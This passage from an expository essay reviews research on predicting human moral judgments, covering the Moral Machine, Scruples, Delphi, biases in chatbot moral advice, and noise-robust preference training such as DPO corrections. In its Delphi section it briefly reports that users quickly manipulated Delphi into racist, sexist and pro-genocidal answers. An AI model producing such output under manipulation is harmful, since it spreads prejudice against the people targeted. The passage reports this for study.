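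These results are better evidence of a pattern than a one-point gain in accuracy would be, because they come from different people answering newly designed questions. They also suggest that reasons can depend on context, as holists claim, since being human counts for less if the human is a criminal.

The final model's 76.8 percent also looks better when compared with the ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how often always choosing the same side would be right. If it would be right about half the time, the original combined model covered 84 percent of the distance from that baseline to the upper bound, and the final one covered 88 percent. The upper bound is probably too high, because it comes from predicting the most common answer to each dilemma in the same data used to test the predictions. A dilemma that only one person judged would count as perfectly predictable. The final model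 may therefore be closer to the true ceiling than these figures suggest. That ceiling would still apply only to models that have no information about who is answering.

### Stories that divide a community

The Moral Machine's designers chose its features in advance, whereas people usually describe moral problems in their own words. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 such descriptions from a Reddit forum where people recount something they did or might do and ask whether they are in the wrong. In one story, the narrator says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door on a salesperson who hasn't yet spoken. All seven people who gave a verdict blamed the salesperson.

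The collection contains 626,714 verdicts, with a median of eight per story. Lourie and colleagues recorded the number of votes for each of five labels, not just the most popular label. In the stories they set aside for development, 54.4 percent of the verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8 percent blamed the story's author, 8.9 percent blamed nobody, and 4.8 percent blamed everybody. The remaining 2.1 percent were requests for more information.

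The model predicts these shares for a new story. A good measure of success is cross-entropy, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual verdict, with lower scores being better. A model that gives every actual verdict a probability of one-half scores 0.693, and one that gives each a probability of 1 scores zero.

No model can score zero if people disagree, because even the best possible predictor could give only the exact share of the community that would choose each label, not the next person's vote. Lourie and colleagues estimated this predictor's score. They couldn't use the observed shares, because seven votes out of seven for one label don't mean that everyone would choose it. Their method combines the votes on each story with the pattern across all stories. For example, the pattern might count as three additional votes, 1.6 of them for "other".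 The estimated share choosing "other" for the salesperson would then be (7 + 1.6) / (7 + 3), or 86 percent. This largely avoids the flaw in the lookup table for the Moral Machine. In simulations that resembled the real data, the estimated score was within about 0.1 percent of the true one.

Scruples is therefore one of the few collections for which we can compare a model with both limits. The last column of the table converts each score into the typical probability that the predictor gave to an actual verdict:

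| Predictor | Cross-entropy | Typical probability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all five labels | 1.609 | 20 |
| The same overall shares for every story | About 1.13 | 32 |
| RoBERTa, the best language model tested | 1.027 | 36 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.735 | 48 |

Lourie and colleagues report a baseline of 1.609, which comes from giving every verdict an equal chance. Measured from there, RoBERTa covered (1.609 − 1.027) / (1.609 − 0.735), or about 67 percent, of the distance to the ceiling. But this baseline is weak, because more than half of all verdicts blame the other person. The second row uses each verdict's overall share instead, and measured from there RoBERTa covered only (1.13 − 1.027) / (1.13 − 0.735), or about 26 percent. (The second row is approximate, because the overall shares give more weight to stories with many votes.) RoBERTa had learned something about the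 stories, but the weak baseline made it seem to have learned most of what it could.

The remaining gap is unlikely to come from disagreement, because the ceiling already allows for that, or from missing facts, because the voters had only the same text. The model was probably too weak or trained on too few stories. RoBERTa was strong in 2020 but is weak by current standards, so a newer model might close much of the gap.

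Lourie and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble following a complicated story than learning basic moral judgments. They also paired about 10,000 short descriptions of actions and asked paid workers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, the actions were putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs and telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library. All five workers thought the second was worse. Because there are only two answers and the pairs were matched at random, a fair baseline gives each action an equal chance, which scores 0.693 (lower is better). RoBERTa scored 0.570 and the best possible score was 0.495, so RoBERTa closed about 62 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score.

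This supports their explanation, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The researchers chose the workers partly for how well they agreed with others, whereas anyone could vote on the forum. Forum users could also read earlier comments before voting, so their verdicts may agree more than independent judgments would.

When a model predicts a 50 percent share for a label, the prediction can mean that the community is evenly divided, or that nearly everyone agrees but the model can't predict on which answer. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their networks to separate these possibilities. The adapted network outputs a positive number for each label, such as 50 and 50 when it predicts an even split, or 0.5 and 0.5 when it predicts near-agreement on an unknown answer. This improved RoBERTa's score on the stories from 1.043 to 1.027, but so did training the ordinary network on the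 average of the votes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping the minority's votes.

### Delphi

The best-known model trained on everyday moral judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI first released in 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white Americans working online. About 1.5 million came from a collection of everyday situations, and the rest came from short moral stories, examples of social prejudice and the ETHICS dataset. Delphi can answer a statement with yes or no, or a description with a short phrase such as "it's rude".

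On new examples from the same collection, Delphi's answers matched the human labels 92.8 percent of the time. GPT-4, tested without examples, matched them 79.5 percent of the time, and GPT-3 60.2 percent. The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on more than a million examples of the expected answers. When GPT-3 received 30 examples with each question, its accuracy rose to 82.8 percent, so some of its earlier errors probably resulted from the unfamiliar format.

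Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi's main result with those of other models, but not with the score from always giving the same answer or with a noise ceiling. Delphi could hardly have done better if the ceiling is 93 percent, but most of its errors were avoidable if the ceiling is 99 percent. The ETHICS examples came from situations chosen to be unambiguous, which raises the ceiling for that part of the collection.

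Delphi scored 86.9 percent after training on a thousandth of the examples, and 93.2 percent on a larger test after training on the full set. The high early score has at least three possible explanations. Everyday moral judgments may follow a simple pattern, Delphi's underlying language model may already have learned much of it from ordinary text, or one type of answer may have been very common. Comparing Delphi with a baseline that always gives the most common answer would help to rule out the last explanation.

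Stronger evidence comes from adding details to a situation to see whether the judgment changes. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which added details could change the verdict. Delphi's judgment always shifted in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5 percent of cases. Delphi could not have done this by memorizing a verdict for each verb.

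Other changes in wording exposed failures. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, Delphi rated "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that an early version rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also quickly found ways to make Delphi give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

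These examples don't show how often Delphi failed, because people share the most embarrassing answers. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi more systematically by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 social groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, or roughly 105. Its error rate was highest for groups defined by wealth or class, at 6.1 percent. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2 percent.

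Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's hopes as well as their prejudices. They may be right, but the two wordings also mean different things. Someone could deny that homeless people have a certain right in practice and still think they should have it. This change is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than the robot and cyborg examples. Either way, Delphi's errors fell more heavily on the poor, which its 92.8 percent accuracy on typical examples did not show.

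Delphi also reflected the society its labels came from. It called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues trained a second version with extra judgments on social justice and other topics where the first had made mistakes. Its error rate on human rights fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. They also combined Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules and had a program look for the conclusion that left the fewest contradictions.

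### Matching the average and matching the spread

General-purpose language models learn about morality from ordinary text and from people's ratings of their answers. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave versions of the Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models generally spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in other respects. *A moral Turing test* reports that two 2022 versions of GPT-3.5 also reproduced people's tendency to judge sacrifices differently when the killing is personal.

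How well a model matches the average human answer depends on whose answers are averaged. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other countries. Replacing a worldwide survey with these models would distort the results, even if the models predicted Americans' answers well.

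A language model can also match the majority without showing that people disagree. Suppose 70 percent of people would save one group of pedestrians and 30 percent would save the other. A model that always chooses to save the first group agrees with the majority every time and with 70 percent of individual answers. But someone who used the model to learn what people think would conclude that nobody would save the second group. Under the cross-entropy measure used for Scruples, predicting the first answer with complete certainty gets the worst possible score, because it assigns zero probability to the answer that 30 percent of people gave.

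Takemoto found signs of this problem, since the models' preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's. Like Dickerson and colleagues' kidney comparisons, this result suggests that a model is a poor substitute for a population, but it does not suggest that a model is more decisive than a typical person.

Refusals complicate such comparisons. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026), researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered in earlier studies. When a model said it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose an option. This makes the answers easier to compare with people's, but it also records a refusal as a choice, much as happens when a judge who would rather toss a coin has to pick an option.

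### When a label or a "no" decides the answer

Even a language model with apparently human preferences may not be responding to the moral content of the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated part of Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 (the 7B chat version), using 50,000 dilemmas, and found almost the same preferences as he did. When they changed the names of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's preferences almost entirely reversed, and it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

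A model's preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the options are unevenly arranged, as Oh and Demberg found they were in Takemoto's dilemmas. Suppose the option that saves the young comes second in 60 percent of the dilemmas. A model that always picks the second option will seem to favour the young by 60 to 40. If relabelling the options makes it always pick the first, it will seem to favour the old by the same margin. With fifty thousand answers, either result would look very precise, even though the model's choices did not depend on the people in the dilemmas.

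When Oh and Demberg then arranged the options evenly, some models had no clear preference on several of the questions. Small changes in wording easily altered the preferences of every model they tested, but the models were accurate under all the wordings on problems without a dilemma. As with people's kidney choices, a test made up of easy cases would therefore overstate the models' consistency.

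*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the first of its four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The models were more altruistic than people in the conflicts. In the moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing or allow assisted suicide, they were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing.

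Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it will often have good reason not to act. But the models favoured inaction even when acting broke no moral rule, so their preference is hard to explain as respect for such rules.

Their second bias was a tendency to answer "no". To see how it differs from favouring inaction, suppose a model answers two versions of a question, with these invented results:

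| Question | Answers "no" | Favours inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Should she report her colleague? | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Should she keep quiet about her colleague? | 40 percent | 60 percent |

The model leans towards keeping quiet with either wording, favouring inaction 75 percent of the time on average. The 30-point difference between the rows comes from the wording, since a "no" favours inaction in the first question and action in the second. A researcher who asked only the first question would overestimate the model's average preference for inaction by 15 points.

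In the second study, nearly 500 people and several models answered logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again leaned towards inaction, and a preprint by Cheung and colleagues reports that all of them except GPT-4o also leaned towards answering "no". People did not lean towards "no". The third study used everyday problems from the same Reddit forum as Scruples and found both biases again, so they don't depend on unusual dilemmas. A model could predict the forum's verdicts fairly well and still give the opposite advice when the question was phrased differently.

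The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version trained further as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without this training did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. The chatbot version's biases therefore probably came from training it to give answers that its developers and users approved of. Raters may reward a cautious "no" without seeing the same question asked the other way round.

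This explanation rests on one family of models. The chatbots in the first study all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have different biases. Still, Centaur is an encouraging result for learning from human judgments, because training on people's answers did not produce the biases that appeared after training on their approval.

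## Studies of how to build models from noisy judgments

If a judge picks patient A three times and patient B once in the same kidney case, the model builder has to decide how to treat the inconsistent answer. The judge may have made a mistake, changed their mind or been torn between the two patients. Each explanation calls for a different treatment, as does disagreement between judges.

### Repeating the question

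If the variation is random error, the simplest treatment is to ask several times and use the most frequent answer. Suppose a judge has a settled view of every case but departs from it 15 percent of the time, independently each time. The majority of three answers is wrong if all three are wrong or exactly two are:

0.15³ + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.061

Taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate from 15 to about 6 percent, and taking the majority of five lowers it below 3 percent. Close cases benefit much less. If the judge errs 40 percent of the time, the majority of three still errs 35 percent of the time.

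Repetition also uses up questions, so someone who only wants to find the judge's rule will usually do better with new cases. By the earlier formula for the effect of noise, an error rate of 15 percent roughly doubles the number of labels a learner needs. With three answers per label, the error rate falls to 6 percent and the learner needs only about 30 percent more labels than it would without noise, but the total number of answers is nearly four times what a perfectly consistent judge would have to give. Repetition is more useful for measuring noise or deciding a particular case.

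The gain also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one case in ten has wording that misleads the judge every time, and the judge errs independently in 5.6 percent of answers to the rest. The overall error rate is again 15 percent, but the majority of three answers is wrong in about 11 percent of cases, and more repetition can't bring this below 10 percent. Asking more people doesn't help if the wording misleads them too. Varying the wording and order between repetitions can help, because opposite influences partly cancel out, but a prejudice that affects the judge under every wording will remain.

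### Correcting for flipped labels

Developers of language models show someone two responses to the same request, record which one the person prefers, and train the model to make such responses more likely. They often have only one label for each comparison. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the Bradley–Terry formula and treats every label as correct. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) changes the method to allow for labels that record the opposite of what the person prefers.

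Write L(A) for the ordinary penalty when the label is "A", which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to A, and L(B) for the penalty when the label is "B". If each label has been flipped with probability ε, the corrected penalty for a comparison labeled "A" is

((1 − ε) × L(A) − ε × L(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

For a comparison labeled "B", L(A) and L(B) swap places. If the person really prefers A, the label is "A" with probability 1 − ε and "B" with probability ε. When the two corrected penalties are averaged using these probabilities as weights, the L(B) terms cancel and L(A) remains. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 90 percent, L(A) is 0.105. With a flip rate of 15 percent, the corrected penalty is −0.365 for the label "A" and 2.773 for the label "B", and their weighted average is again 0.105.

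An older method, label smoothing, adds the reversed penalty instead of subtracting it. This keeps the model from becoming too confident but biases the result. Suppose someone always prefers A in a certain comparison and 15 percent of the labels are flipped. With enough labels, ordinary training would give A a probability of 85 percent, and smoothing would give it about 75 percent. The corrected penalty would push the probability towards the true figure of 100 percent.

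The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, that this chance is below one-half, and that the researcher knows it. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the flip rate by testing different values on held-out data. A uniform rate fits the kidney judgments badly, because a rate low enough for the easy cases would explain almost none of the variation in the cases that divided people.

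*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes a similar criticism of noise-correction methods in general, since people disagree more about ambiguous requests. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore proposes estimating a separate flip probability for each pair from its features. But with only one answer per comparison, there is a limit to what any method can detect. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate it for someone who knows the true difference d between the two scores and considers a flipped label as likely as a correct one. The best possible test will misclassify the label with probability

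1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The test is wrong only 1 percent of the time when the difference is 4.6, but when the difference is 1.1 it is wrong 25 percent of the time, however much other data the researcher has. A strange answer to an easy case is therefore good evidence of a slip, but in a close case the researcher often can't tell whether an answer was a slip.

Researchers usually test these methods by deliberately flipping some of the labels. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), the researchers flipped 40 percent of them. Human raters then compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. They preferred the uncorrected DPO model's responses 62.6 percent of the time, and those of two corrected versions 67.6 and 69.0 percent of the time. This suggests that correction helps, although with 100 test examples the gap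 could be due to chance. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that label smoothing and Chowdhury and colleagues' correction both slowed the loss of performance from random flips, but that the loss was still noticeable at higher flip rates.

Correcting for noise can do harm when the errors are systematic. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to response length, which created a bias towards shorter responses. When at least 20 percent of the labels were flipped, a method designed to cope with noise did worse than ordinary DPO. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them, but nobody knows which labels are wrong for real moral judgments.

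### Models that outperform their judges

A model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the test scores of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at 11 scores for each patient and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He used the diagnoses only to check the results.

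The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the typical model's correlated 0.31. The model did better than the psychologist in 25 of 29 comparisons. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 percent of comparisons. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, but a formula always gives them the same rating.

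The formula also leaves out anything the psychologist noticed that a weighted sum can't represent. Goldberg's equation for the difference between model and psychologist includes both effects:

difference = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum that best fits them, and Rₛ is the corresponding correlation for the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and ratings that these sums leave unexplained, so it is positive if the psychologist's departures from the formula tend to be right. With Goldberg's averages (0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C), the model's correlation with the diagnoses gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 from ignoring valid departures. The small net gain agrees with the observed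 one.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared judges and their models with formulas that had nothing to do with the judges' weights. In some, the weights were random, except that each feature counted in the right direction. In others, every feature had the same weight. The table gives the average correlations with the true outcomes:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Their models | Random weights | Equal weights |
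|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better. Any formula that adds up relevant features with the right signs would probably have done about as well, so the models didn't succeed by capturing each judge's special insight.

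This helps with predicting grades, but not with representing a moral view, which depends on the weights. Dawes points out that if two features are unrelated, a sum that counts the first twice has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second twice. But hard moral choices are often hard because an advantage on one feature comes with a disadvantage on another. If the correlation between the two features is −0.8, the correlation between the two sums is zero. A small error in the weights could then reverse many decisions.

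Goldberg's result is difficult to apply to morality for a more basic reason. He recommends modeling judges when nobody knows the right answers, but he needed the actual diagnoses to show that this worked. A hospital can check how many years a transplant added to a patient's life, but not whether those years should have counted for more than another patient's dependents. Goldberg also cites a warning that models of judges will reproduce any misconception the judges share.

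Researchers could test a weaker claim, that a model matches a judge's settled view better than the judge's quick answers do. They could collect the cases where the model and the judge disagreed, and ask the judge to reconsider them carefully without seeing either answer. If the judge usually ended up agreeing with the model, that would support using the model's answers in place of the quick ones, though it wouldn't show that the settled view was right.

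### When the judge has changed or is torn

Averaging a judge's answers across sessions is a mistake when the judge's view has really changed. Suppose a judge favours patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two. The majority answer is A, which the judge may no longer accept. Keswani and colleagues, in their paper on active learning, suggest ignoring some of the earliest answers or giving more weight to recent ones. If each session counts half as much as the one after it, B gets about 77 percent of the total weight.

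If the judge hasn't changed, these weights waste nearly half of the data, because five sessions reduce random error only about as much as 2.8 equally weighted ones would. The last session may also be the least careful, so when the stakes are high it would be safer to ask the judge again.

If the judge is torn, there may be no single answer to recover. A researcher can record the proportion of answers favoring each patient, or let the judge answer "undecided", as in the experiments that offered a coin toss. Luo and colleagues treat forced choices between tied options as uninformative and can keep them from influencing training. This prevents arbitrary choices from distorting the weights, but it discards evidence that the judge found the options hard to choose between. Recording half a vote for each patient would keep that evidence, though it would make a torn judge look indifferent.

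### When judges disagree

Averaging people's answers works well if they are all estimating the same fact. In Goldberg's study, the average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. Modeling this average didn't improve it, probably because averaging had already removed most of the random error. But when people disagree about values, averaging also removes differences that aren't errors.

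Suppose, with invented weights, that patient A has two more dependents than patient B, while B has waited four years longer:

| | Weight per dependent | Weight per year waiting | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | +1.60 |
| Judge 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| Judge 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.18 | +0.03 |

Judge 1 thinks one dependent is worth ten years of waiting, and the other two think it is worth four months. The average policy makes it worth about two years and one month, which none of the judges believes. It also gives the kidney to A, although two of the three judges would give it to B. Judges 2 and 3 have the same priorities, but Judge 3 answers less consistently and so has smaller fitted weights. Averaging the weights therefore gives Judge 3 less influence, even though nobody decided that this is fair.

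Fitting a separate model for each judge makes these choices visible. The hospital could count each model as one vote, or it could put the weights on a common scale before averaging them. It would have to justify either rule, but the people affected could at least see which rule it used and whose views it overruled. If someone pools all the answers before training, nobody can tell from the resulting model how much the judges disagreed.

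Dawes gives an example of how combining views openly can satisfy everyone. In the 1970s, people in Denver argued about whether the police should switch to a new kind of bullet. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping an attacker against injuring people and endangering bystanders, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. They found a bullet that was better at stopping attackers than the existing one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

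Equal weights worked partly because one option improved on the old bullet in every respect, so people could accept it without agreeing on the weights. When one patient has more dependents and the other has waited longer, neither choice is better in every respect, and people can dispute equal weights as much as any others.

### Letting the model choose the questions

Fitting a model for each person takes many answers. Active learning reduces the number by using the answers so far to choose each new question, usually according to how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely to be the person's. If one predicts A with 90 percent probability and the other predicts A with 10 percent, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. If both predict A with 50 percent probability, the answer provides no information about which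 set is right, because both sets predict it equally well.

As the researcher learns more, the informative questions get harder to answer. If earlier answers show that the judge values one dependent at between four and six years of life, the next question has to compare a patient with one more dependent to a patient with about five more years of life. The judge will see little difference between these patients, and people's answers are least stable in such cases.

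Keswani and colleagues used simulated judges to test whether active learning still helps when judgments are unstable. Most judges had a random weight for each of 3 to 15 features and answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. One active learning method chose the comparison closest to the boundary between predicting A and predicting B. Another, a Bayesian method, chose the one expected to give the most information. The researchers compared both methods with choosing comparisons at random. They tested each fitted model on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 judges.

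In one set of simulations, each judge's weights changed once. Some judges began to use only their most important feature, others went from one feature to all of them, and others switched to new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and soon did better than random questions again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their questions using answers that no longer reflected the judge's weights.

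Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the fitted model couldn't represent the judge's rule. The researchers fitted weighted sums to judges who used if-then rules, let one feature change the importance of another, or considered facts missing from the descriptions. The larger the mismatch, the smaller the advantage over random questions. For judges with if-then rules and few features, active learning was sometimes worse than random questions.

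The effect of noise depended on its source. When the judge's weights stayed fixed and errors were most common in close cases, the Bayesian method still did better than asking random questions, even with a lot of noise. Hard questions can therefore be worth asking, because an unreliable answer to a useful question can reveal more than a reliable answer to an obvious one. But when the weights varied from answer to answer, as they might if the judge were torn, active learning did hardly better than random questions at almost any level of noise.

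The simulations may make active learning look better than it would be with people. The simulated judges didn't get tired, and their changes of view didn't depend on which questions they saw. A person answering one painful dilemma after another might start clicking at random or settle on a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with people would be needed. Mixing in some random questions and repeating a few early ones would be a sensible precaution, since the repeated answers could reveal a change of view before it misdirects many later questions.

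### Models closer to how people decide

Since choosing the wrong kind of model is costly, some researchers have tried to build models around the rules people report using. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, divide a decision into two steps. The judge first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, or by noting only whether a patient has dependents and not how many. The judge then compares the edited descriptions. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing A depends on

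h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁) + h₂(a₂) − h₂(b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and h₁ is the judge's way of editing it. If h₁ is 0 for no dependents and 1 for one or more, a second child makes no difference. A more complex version lets one feature change how the judge edits another.

Cousins and colleagues fitted separate models to 15 and 40 participants from Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies, using 70 percent of each person's answers to predict the rest. The better version of their model was 90 percent accurate in both studies. Logistic regression, which uses an ordinary weighted sum, was 90 percent accurate in the first and 89 percent in the second. Their model did better than logistic regression on simulated judges (89 percent against 85), but the researchers had designed those judges to use the kinds of rules the model was meant to find.

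The main benefit is therefore a more informative description of the judge, if the description is correct. According to the model, one participant cared much more about whether a patient had any dependents than about how many, and considered years of life only when a patient had no dependents. This resembles what people said in interviews about kidney decisions. But the model predicted this participant's answers only slightly better than logistic regression did (78 percent against 76), so the evidence that it found the participant's real rule is weak. Asking the same person to explain their choices would have been a better test.

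Because the model gives every patient a single score, it also can't represent a rule that produces cycles, as one interviewee's rule about years of life and dependents could. Cousins and colleagues say their assumptions describe the process people would ideally follow, and they ask whether such a model would match people's actual judgments or an idealized version of them.

Collecting reasons along with choices might help with both problems. As an alternative to relying on comparisons alone, Keswani and colleagues mention methods that ask people to describe their motivations. If a judge says that working hours shouldn't matter, a researcher could set the weight on working hours to zero and need fewer answers to estimate the other weights. But people can misreport their reasons, so the researcher should also check whether the judge's choices agree with the stated rule.

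### Whether removing noise removes moral sensitivity

All these methods are open to the objection that apparent noise may be a judge responding to something important that the model leaves out. Suppose a judge usually favours the patient who would gain more years of life, but makes an exception for anyone who once donated a kidney to a relative. If only 6 of 600 comparisons include such a donor, and the data don't record the donation, the exceptions will look like mistakes. A simple model will ignore them and still predict 99 percent of the judge's choices.

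Some methods could reverse the exceptions instead of just ignoring them. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight between 1, which means trusting it completely, and 0, which means training the model as if the judge had given the opposite answer. Labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions can end up with a weight of 0. This is useful if the judge clicked on the wrong patient, but here it would train the model to favour the other patient over the former donor.

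Goldberg's results are some evidence for this worry. On average, the psychologists' departures from their own formulas contained a little valid information, which the models lost. The models did better overall only because they gained slightly more from consistency. Moral cases have no equivalent of a diagnosis to show which effect is larger, and a model that improves the average decision could still make a bad one about an unusual patient.

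Showing a judge the exceptional cases several times can separate random slips from deliberate exceptions. If a judge errs at random 10 percent of the time, the chance of three errors in a row on the same case is only 0.1 percent, whereas someone who cares about past donations should make the exception every time. But someone who is prejudiced against obese patients may also depart from the rule every time, and repetition can't distinguish that prejudice from moral sensitivity. Someone still has to ask for the judge's reason and decide whether it is good.
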